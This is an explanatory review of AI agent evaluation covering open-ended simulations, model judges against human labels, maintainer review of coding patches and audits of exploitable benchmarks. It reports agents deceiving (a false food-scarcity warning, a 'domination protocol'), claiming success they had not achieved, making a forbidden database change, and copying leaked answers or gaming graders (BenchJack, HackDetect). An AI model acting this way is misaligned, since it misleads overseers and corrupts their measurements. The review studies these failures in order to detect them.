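*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, does not use the observer's judgments to select agents. Its world is a 50-by-50 grid that starts with 20 language-model agents. They lose one unit of energy per step, eat to regain it, and die when it runs out or after 100 steps. They can talk, give or steal energy, have offspring, and leave written notes that others can read and revise. In most conditions, agents are told they have "no set goal" and may choose their own. Survival still matters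 because only living agents can reproduce.

Two Claude models read the logs after each run. They tagged behaviour such as altruism and deception, rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes, and inferred which notes had influenced which. The agents never saw these judgements, so they could not adapt to them. The table compares three of the eight conditions, each averaged over five runs of at most 3,000 steps. In one condition, agents could write notes but not read them. In another, food was plentiful and agents could see their last 20 steps instead of only one.

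| Condition | Steps survived | Notes per agent | Highly novel notes | Longest line of descent between notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 175 |
| Unreadable notes | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 51 |
| Plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 102 |

Each condition comes first on at least one measure. Populations lived longest when nobody could read the notes. When food was plentiful, the share of highly novel notes was about five times that in the standard condition. *TerraLingua* favours the standard condition because it defines open-endedness as new ideas that later agents keep and build on, whereas novelty alone could be noise. Agents instructed to be creative wrote 9.62 notes each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations lasted only 108 steps on average.

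A population that lives longer has more time to build a line of descent, so the lengths of these lines need to be interpreted with care. The longest lines grew by about 24 notes per 100 steps with plentiful food, compared with about 10 in the standard condition. The condition in which agents could not read any existing note serves as a rough control, and the judge still inferred lines of 51 notes there. Messages and the agents' own memories may have carried some ideas from note to note, but some of the links may be false. The team compared the judge's analyses with human assessments and acknowledges that the judge can misclassify events.

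The novelty ratings also depend on what came before. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 out of 5 because it appeared at the first step. A person who had watched many such worlds would probably have expected it.

An agent can be rated highly for invention and still behave badly. The judge sorted notes into four categories of increasing social complexity, with rules, leadership claims and ideologies at the top. One note in the top category was a "domination protocol" that called for seizing the best food and eliminating or neutralising rival groups. Another agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others out of its way. Hostile and deceptive acts like these were rare, which the paper attributes partly to the cooperative habits language models acquire in training.

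### Scoring every policy under every reward

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) let the rewards evolve. A language model writes short reward programs, and the system trains a separate policy on each one. The environments are a card-handling world and three physics simulations with their original task rewards removed. The system then scores every policy under every reward in the population, which gives a cross-fitness matrix where $F[i,j]$ is policy $i$'s average total under reward $j$.

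Suppose the orchard has two rewards, one for picking apples and one for hitting rivals with the beam. A "picker" trained on the first and a "fighter" trained on the second might score as follows.

| Policy | Apples picked | Rivals hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picker | 10 | 1 |
| Fighter | 4 | 9 |
| Random actions | 2 | 2 |

The cross-fitness matrix is the two-by-two block for the picker and the fighter, with each policy's score on its own reward on the diagonal. A reward and its policy survive together if that policy scores at least as high on the reward as every other policy in the population, and higher than random actions:

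$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad\text{and}\quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i].$$

Both pairs of policy and reward survive in this example. If the fighter had gathered 12 apples after driving off its rivals, the picker and the apple reward would both have disappeared. In one card-world run, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle displaced the specialists on four simpler rewards in this way, but new rewards later restored the variety.

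To measure diversity, the system first rescales each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The picker's row becomes $(1,0)$ and the fighter's $(0,1)$. The diversity score is the average, over all pairs of policies, of

$$1 - \frac{f_i \cdot f_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_j\rVert},$$

where $f_i$ is the rescaled row for policy $i$. Rows that point in the same direction give 0, and the picker and fighter give 1, the maximum. Rescaling keeps a reward with large numbers from dominating, but it also hides the size of differences. If the fighter had picked 9.9 apples, its rescaled apple score would still be 0.

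One prompted language model, the Planner, reads the matrix and proposes what kinds of reward to try next, while another writes the code. Across four environments with three runs each, final diversity averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a version without the Planner and 0.16 for one that wrote new rewards without building on survivors. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the Planner is instructed to explore more when this same diversity score is low, so the system uses the reported score to guide its search. Each method also computes diversity from its own rewards, as Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge, so the three averages aren't on the same scale.

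They therefore ran a test on ten card tasks, which they had fixed before evolution began and kept out of the search. For each run, they froze 15 randomly chosen surviving policies and trained a controller to choose which one acted at each step. They compared the controller with a new policy trained on each task for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win. After 5,000 episodes, the controller's win rate was 46.7% with the full system's policies and 48.3% with those evolved without the Planner. After 10,000 episodes, the rates were 61.7% and 53.3%.

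Ten tasks and three runs make 30 comparisons, so the later gap amounts to 18.5 wins against 16. The returns for each task imply that two of the 2.5 extra wins came from a task about emptying the hand quickly. On that task, the full system narrowly beat the newly trained policy in two runs, even though its average return was lower than that of the version without the Planner (6.33 against 6.55). The test is good evidence that evolved policies can be reused, but weak evidence that the Planner makes them more useful.

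The ten tasks were not part of the search, but several resemble rewards that evolved during it, such as those for putting cards in ascending order, collecting three matching cards and placing a card between two equal ones. The test also does not count the resources used to evolve the policies.

None of these results show whether a behaviour is good by an outside standard. The picker and the fighter both survive and get the maximum diversity score, but an evaluator who values living trees and peace might fail both. Even the ten new tasks measure only whether the policies are useful for those tasks. Bolouri's team recommends independent evaluation and human approval before anyone uses such a system outside a simulation.

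### Choosing a standard before or after the run

Some researchers, cited by Kumar and colleagues, hold that open-endedness cannot be quantified at all. Kumar and colleagues instead put the subjective part into the choice of representation, which then stands in for the observer. The orchard supports this approach, because judging by the rulebook and judging by the harvest lead to opposite verdicts, and nothing in the orchard determines which one matters. Habitats comes closest to working without an outside observer, since its population supplies its own standards. But those standards change from one generation to the next and differ between methods, so a fair comparison still required ten fixed tasks.

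The case against choosing a standard in advance is that it limits what researchers can discover. *TerraLingua* argues that preset measures require researchers to name the dimensions along which a system will vary, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions that nobody anticipated. ASAL illustrates the problem because it evaluates only images, so it would miss a change in a society's laws if the members kept moving in the same patterns.

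This is a good argument against relying only on preset measures, but it doesn't remove the need for an observer. TerraLingua's team also settled on fixed tags and rating scales after looking at exploratory runs, and included a tag for unexpected behaviour. Choosing a measure after all the results are in is also risky, because someone who had seen the table above could pick one that made any of the three conditions the winner. Researchers can reduce both risks by fixing the measures for their main comparison beforehand and keeping full logs, so that later observers can apply a new measure to every condition.

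Evaluators may need less foresight to set standards of conduct than to design measures of novelty, because they can forbid a kind of harm without listing the tactics that cause it. A rule against deception covers the false food warning even if nobody expected agents to write warnings. Violations can still be hard to recognise. The warning alone could have passed for an honest mistake, but the agent had stated in its recorded reasoning that it meant to mislead others.

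## Studies comparing human judgement, automatic rewards and model judges

Unlike the agents in those simulated worlds, agents in most benchmarks have a set task, such as buying a product, changing a booking or fixing a bug, and people can usually tell whether an agent did it. Researchers can therefore ask people to judge a sample of runs and compare their verdicts with those of an automatic reward or a model judge. This reveals two kinds of error. A false pass is a run that the reward or model judge accepts but that does not meet the evaluator's standard, and a false fail is the reverse. Such studies treat human labels as the standard, although human labelers also make mistakes.

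### Rules that reject successful runs

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four language models. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from shopping to updating schedules in office software. Six researchers with experience of web agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agents' recorded reasoning. For each trajectory, they labelled whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and, for success, with the benchmarks' own scoring rules.

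A grader's precision is the share of the runs it accepted that really succeeded, so false passes lower it. Its recall is the share of successful runs that it accepted, so false fails lower it. The benchmarks' rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every 100 runs that the experts counted as successes, the rules accepted 56, plus about 11 failures, for a total of 67 apparent successes. The judge accepted 83, plus about 36 failures, for a total of 119.

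The rules often rejected good answers because of how they were phrased. In one task, the agent had to find the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it would reject a full sentence stating that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park.

Rules don't have to be this strict. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, the rules accepted 91.9% of the successful runs and none of the failures. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes checks that read the state of an application after the agent finishes. These checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge with the same checklist matched them on 95. The developers used their own finished versions of the checks, so the result is better evidence of what careful rules can achieve than of how well typical rules perform.

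On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, neither the rules nor the judge underrated every agent's success rate by a constant amount. A constant error would at least have left the agents correctly ranked.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

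Claude's success rate was 24 points lower under the rules than under the experts' judgements, but Qwen's was only 4 points lower. Under the model judge, Qwen's rate was 19 points higher than the experts' figure, and the other agents' rates were 5 to 9 points higher. The rules and the judge both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. These reversals could be due to chance, since each depends on two or three runs out of about 78. The uneven errors are the larger problem, because a reader can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

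### Judges that accept the agent's account

Lù and colleagues also examined why a GPT-4o judge accepted failed runs. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page but stated in its reasoning that it had the right one, and the judge accepted this. In a third, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then claimed success, which the judge repeated.

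Giving the judge more information did not reliably fix this. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when it saw only the final screenshot, 61.5% when it saw only a text description of the page's structure, and 62.1% when it saw both. These small differences give no sign that the extra material helped. Evidence that does not depend on the agent's account may be more useful. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could use tools to inspect the environment scored on average 0.13 higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, than judges that only read the trajectory. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) nevertheless describes model judges as unreliable on long trajectories.

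A judge can also be much more accurate on one question than on another. When asked whether an agent had repeated itself, the most precise GPT-4o judge had 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall. When asked about side effects, it caught 91.7% of the runs that the experts had flagged, but the experts agreed with only 7.7% of its flags. The experts found side effects in about 7% of runs, while these figures imply that the judge reported them in roughly three-quarters. Part of this gap may come from the question, which asked about unnecessary actions that "could lead to" side effects and, read literally, could cover almost any unnecessary action.

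The expert labels are fairly consistent, with two annotators agreeing on success 89.3% of the time, but this was tested only on the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs. The agents and judges date from early 2025 or earlier, so the precision figures may not describe current judges.

### One cancelled reservation, four evaluators

Im's study of airline and retail agents includes a newer judge. The study labels the task, the company's policy and the decision to change the database separately, so an agent that correctly confirms a request but then applies it to the wrong item fails on the task and the change but passes on policy. The annotators saw neither the answer key nor any automatic verdict.

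The forbidden cancellation described earlier shows how the evaluators differ. The benchmark's own scoring fails the run but reports only a mismatch with the answer key, while the model judge passes it. The third evaluator, the same judge given the policy document, was no better at catching forbidden changes.

The fourth evaluator is the simple check that uses the answer key to determine whether a change was expected. It correctly identifies the fault, which is that the agent made a change it should not have made. Im suggests that a company without a key could specify in advance which types of request call for a change. That would be difficult for airline cancellations, because whether one is allowed can depend on the fare and timing as well as the type of request.

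The benchmark's scoring failed 1,007 of the 2,160 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of those. The judge failed only 17 episodes that the scoring passed. Im used the human labels to determine which evaluator was wrong. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly, with wrong passes and wrong failures as shares of all episodes. The figures come from the 120 labelled episodes, weighted to represent the full set.

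| Evaluator | Agreement | False passes | False fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Simple check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |

The smaller judge was far too lenient. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed about as many episodes as it wrongly failed until it received the policy. It then failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had judged correct in every respect. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and needs to be measured again when a developer changes either one.

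The simple check agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did without the policy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the check would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation when a cancellation was due.

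None of these evaluators was good at recognising policy violations. A rule that always answered "compliant" would have agreed with the annotators on 68.8% of episodes, and no evaluator did better. The benchmark's own scoring checks only the outcome, so it can miss an agent that violates policy but reaches the right result. Im cites another study of the same airline tasks in which 8–17% of the agents' changes to the database violated policy even though the final database was correct.

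Missing evidence can instead lead a model to give false fails. In some conditions, a second model checked each proposed change before the agent could make it. In one retail episode, this model rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The agent had already looked up the status, but the software that prepared the evidence cut each message to 800 characters, and the status appeared at character 950. The agent never made the change. The benchmark failed the run, although the judge that read the conversation passed it.

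Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. The episodes also cover only two kinds of customer service and two agent models from 2025, so the error rates may be quite different for other tasks or models.

### Tests that accept code maintainers would reject

Coding agents usually earn their reward by passing tests. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent succeeds if its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes the task's tests. Project maintainers want more from a patch than passing tests. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that a patch can pass every test and still add needless complexity, duplicate existing logic or handle errors badly.

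In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept such patches. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch, though METR says they may sometimes have guessed. They either accepted the patch or asked for changes and gave a reason. In its main analysis, METR used only the reviews of patches that had passed the tests and counted every patch that had failed them as rejected.

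The models' success rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did, after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected patches for reasons that point to different problems with the reward. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed the kind of error they were meant to catch. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to detect. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Test scores therefore improved clearly, but the improvement was much less useful to a maintainer who wanted a finished patch.

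The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the reviewer was strict or the project had demanding standards.

The evidence on whether the difference is growing is weaker. Models' success rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when measured by the maintainers' decisions than when measured by the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the success rate rose faster by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by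 the maintainers' decisions. METR considers its finding of a large difference reliable, but not any conclusion about whether the difference is growing.

METR does not claim that the gap reflects a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the code-quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24-point figure should not be applied to current agents without a new study.

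METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 had found an even larger gap on 18 tasks from two other projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged (added to the project) as it stood. One of the four was a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji. It did the same thing as the human version, but it was long-winded, repeated unnecessary checks and lacked proper tests and documentation.

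The reviewers estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 more minutes of work on average, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. These reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, knew that an AI had written the patches, and counted missing tests as a failure. The later study is therefore better evidence of what maintainers would accept.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

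The maintainers in the 2026 study also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had previously merged. They accepted only 68% of them. If reviewers turn down a third of the patches that their own projects have already accepted, a rejected AI patch is not necessarily a bad one. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate for AI patches}}{0.68}.$$

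A model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate would be 34.9 points instead of 24.2. These gaps imply that an average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

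Dividing the acceptance rate for a model's patches by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers accept good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If half of a model's patches were good, and maintainers accepted 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, they would accept 39% overall, and the adjusted rate would be 57% instead of 50%. The adjusted rate could also be too low. If the maintainers accepted some human patches because they recognised them from their project's history, 68% is too high and the adjustment is too small.

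The 68% is an estimate from 47 patches, and METR's error margins do not account for this. An ordinary 95% interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%. If the other averages stay fixed, the gap could be between roughly 16 and 30 points. Its size is therefore less certain than the published margin implies, but its direction is not in doubt.

METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there, which suggests that much of the inconsistency is about finishing touches. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

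### When errors become training signals

An automatic reward is too strict when it requires something the evaluator doesn't care about, such as an exact phrase, and too lenient when it omits something the evaluator does care about, such as readable code. The same reward can have both faults. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set of tests can correctly fail the buggy program and pass the official repair, yet accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. To look for wrongly rejected patches in SWE-bench Verified, METR showed maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems. The sample was small and not random, but the result contrasts sharply with that for the web rules, which rejected 44% of successful runs.

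If developers train a web agent only on runs that a grader accepts, false passes add failed runs to the training data and false fails exclude successful ones. At the precision rates that Lù and colleagues measured, about 30 of every 100 training examples selected by the GPT-4o judge would be failures, compared with about 16 of every 100 selected by the rules. But the rules would also exclude almost half of the successful runs.

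In an open-ended environment, the runs that a strict reward discards may include many of the most inventive ones. A rule that describes the expected solution will reject an equally valid alternative, such as a different product listing. Training on a strict reward can therefore teach an agent to stick to the solutions the reward's designers thought of. A lenient reward accepts some failed runs, so training on it can teach the agent to repeat those failures.

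Asking a judge several times and accepting a run only if every answer is a pass can reduce false passes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that ZeroGUI greatly reduced false passes this way. This can work only if the judge's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. Im's main judge almost always repeated its verdict, so requiring two passes changed its agreement with people by less than two percentage points.

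Lù and colleagues, like Im, tested judges on agents that had not trained against those judges, so a judge that does well in these comparisons may still do worse as a training reward. The survey describes keeping judges reliable during this kind of training as an open problem.

### What human labels cannot settle

More labels can show how consistently people apply a standard, but not which standard they should apply. Im's annotators at first agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. They met to clarify the criterion and decided that an agent complied if the situation at the end of the conversation complied, even if the agent had broken a rule earlier and corrected it. When they relabelled the episodes, they agreed on 74%. But both now answered "compliant" more often, which makes chance agreement more likely, and agreement corrected for chance did not improve. The meeting had also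 changed what the label meant. A company that wants to know how often its agents break rules might reasonably prefer a criterion that counts violations the agent later corrects.

Sometimes a task leaves the right answer open. One task in METR's 2025 review asked for a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The human version returned nothing, while the agent's version returned the list, which lets a programmer chain several operations together. The agent's version also skipped empty positions, which the human version did not. Neither the instructions nor the tests covered these differences, and METR's reviewer could not say which behaviour was right. A panel of reviewers could vote on it, but they would be deciding what the function should do rather than measuring whether the agent had followed its instructions.

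An expert's approval is also only partial evidence of quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined patches in which AI agents reorganised existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags likely mistakes and poor style. They also merged some that raised security warnings, with no visible discussion of security. Some of these warnings may have been trivial or ignored for good reason, but the developers may also have missed real faults. The decision to merge doesn't show which happened, and some faults become apparent only when someone has to change the code again.

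## Audits of published benchmarks and their run logs

Comparing verdicts can show that a grader was wrong about a run, but often not why. The agent may have found a leaked answer, or the task may have been impossible. Auditors look for such causes in the benchmark itself. In the orchard example, they would check the task (do the instructions make clear what counts as a good run?), the environment (can an agent reach the buggy tile or the apple counter?) and the grader (does the counter credit only real apples?). They would also read the logs of past runs to see what the agents did, and the published report to see whether it mentions known faults.

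### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It rests on two equivalences:

$$\text{capability} \;\overset{\text{task validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\; \text{task success} \;\overset{\text{outcome validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\; \text{passing grade}$$

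Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. A website that blocks an agent for sending too many requests breaks task validity, because a capable agent then fails. A test suite that accepts a wrong patch breaks outcome validity. A better grader can fix the second problem but not the first, because the agent still can't complete the task.

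Real benchmarks never meet these conditions exactly, because capable agents sometimes make mistakes and weak ones sometimes succeed by luck. The checklist therefore breaks the conditions into practical checks. For task validity, these include whether the tools work, whether data from an earlier task remains in the environment, whether the agent can see the answers, and whether a reference program can solve the task. The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For example, a grader that searches for the right words should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether the developers disclose known flaws and statistical uncertainty.

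Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. These totals don't distinguish a flaw that affects one task from one that affects every task, so the team also measured how much some of the flaws changed scores.

The best-known case is tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in Im's study. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse, so the grader passes the run if the database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of these tasks, even though it can't look up a booking or read a fare rule. It scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%.

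Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of task validity in their introduction but list it under outcome checks in their results. Both descriptions fit, because the agent passes without having the capability being tested, and an unchanged database is weak evidence of a correct refusal. Removing the impossible tasks would fix the score, but the benchmark would stop testing refusal. Requiring the agent to explain why it can't make the change would keep that test.

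KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or layout in memory. Flaws can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, 13 of the 46 web-browser problems no longer worked because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. The broken problems make up 28% of that part, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all of them. The figure therefore looks more like an upper limit.

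### Which faults developers have repaired

The clearest example of a repaired benchmark is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software. For one type of attack, its grader counted signs of an attempt as success, which overstated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also reach another target by an unintended route. Zhu and colleagues fixed both faults. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that the benchmark's developers had closed several loopholes in a new version. CAISI was preparing to adopt those changes in its own tests.

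Repairs elsewhere have been less complete. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, including four that Zhu and colleagues had also assessed: SWE-bench, MLE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. They could still pass nearly all the tasks in each of the four without doing the work. WebArena's text matching still accepted a list of possible answers, a flaw that Zhu and colleagues had criticised a year earlier.

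The 2026 audit did not cover tau-bench. That benchmark's successor, tau2-bench, also compares the final database with an answer key, so an agent that does nothing would still pass any task whose key is the unchanged database, unless another check fails it.

### Flaws that an agent could use

Wang and Li's team audited benchmarks with BenchJack, an automated system built on a coding agent. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, lists possible flaws, and builds a program that tries to get the highest score without doing any tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to an agent during an ordinary run. The team sorted flaws into eight classes. The table gives the number of benchmarks in which each class enabled the main exploit, with some benchmarks counted twice.

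| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs material that the agent controls | 2 |
| Judge manipulation | Text in an answer can act as instructions to a model judge | 0 |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1 |
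| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than success | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | 0 |

BenchJack's programs passed nearly every task on nine of the ten benchmarks. It also listed 219 separate flaws. Most affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of severity. Excessive permissions, for example, rarely break a benchmark by themselves but make other flaws more damaging.

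The team then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but a second BenchJack search found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. How well a patch worked depended mainly on the benchmark's original design. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, patches to the code can't separate them, and the benchmark needs a new structure.

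On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a stronger auditor might. A patch can also make a grader too strict, so developers should check that the patched grader still passes solutions they know to be correct.

These results are strong evidence that the flaws exist, because running an exploit shows whether it gets the score, but they are not evidence that agents on public leaderboards used the flaws. BenchJack studies the grading code before it builds an exploit, while an agent under test may never see that code or try to attack it.

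### From a shortcut to a misleading score

HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues released in July 2026, starts from completed agent runs. It distinguishes whether the benchmark made a shortcut available (which the paper calls an exposure), whether the agent used that shortcut, and whether the grader then gave credit that overstates the agent's capability.

Exposed answers do not imply that an agent used them or received misleading credit. In one task on AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent had access to a file containing the expected results but ignored it and wrote a genuine program. Credit can also be misleading when the agent has not used any exposed answers. On another benchmark, an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full marks for an empty submission.

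HackDetect first filters a run's records for possible evidence. A model judge then receives the benchmark's rules and one piece of evidence at a time, and can look up more in the saved files. It must cite the exact records behind its verdict, and software checks that those records exist. A verdict of misleading credit requires evidence that the affected work earned points.

The team applied this method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The rate of problems was highest on Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where the judge flagged 67.0% of the 494 passing runs, or about a third of all 960 attempts. Most often, the agent had found the paper the task was based on and copied its solution.

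AutoLab's rate was almost the same, at 66.7%, but it counts the 24 of 36 tasks that contained a shortcut, including those where the agent did honest work. On every other benchmark the rate was 21.7% or lower, and on several it was zero. For five of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the team had picked out suspicious runs in advance, so these rates can't show how common the problem is, and an average across all 15 benchmarks would mean little.

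The figures also depend on the accuracy of the judge, which was GPT-5.5 by default. On 53 human-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 with a genuine derivation. If its error rates were similar across all the passing runs, the true share of copied solutions would be above 80%. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but it suggests that 67.0% is more likely too low than too high. By default, GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs, which made up 283 of the 494 passing runs.

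### How much a shortcut adds

Where a suitable comparison exists, Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The result depends on how the auditor obtains the second score. Take the orchard agent that gathers 8 apples and picks up 3 false credits from the buggy tile, for a score of 11. Deducting the false credits gives a gap of 3. If the auditor repairs the tile and runs the agent again, however, it may spend the extra time picking and gather 10 apples, for a gap of 1. The deduction measures how much credit the agent did not earn, while the rerun measures how much its score depended on the flaw.

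According to the software company Hyrax (2026), an audit by Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. In the same audit, blocking the sources lowered its score only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve many of those problems without looking up the fix.

HackDetect's gaps range from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, but there are only five of them.

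| Case | Gap | Source of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty summary with full marks | 1.00 | New score after checking that the submission was valid |
| EdgeBench, fault in the scoring | 0.859 | EdgeBench's developers |
| EdgeBench, feedback that revealed the answers | 0.835 | EdgeBench's developers |
| Data whose order revealed cause and effect | 0.621 | Test with the order hidden |
| Frontier Science, copied solutions | 0.447 | Runs that did not use the source paper |

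These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they don't show how much a typical shortcut adds. EdgeBench's developers chose to report the two failures in their benchmark, and Shao's team constructed the fourth case to test its own method. Calculating a gap also requires a comparison score, which people are more likely to produce when they already suspect a serious fault.

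Frontier Science is the only case based on a large group of ordinary runs, but its comparison is less controlled than the others. The gap is the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). If the agents in the second group could search but failed to find the paper, or misunderstood it, they may have done worse in other ways too. Running the same agents on the same tasks with the paper blocked would give a better estimate.

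### What counts as cheating

CAISI searched its own old logs for similar problems. In its review, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

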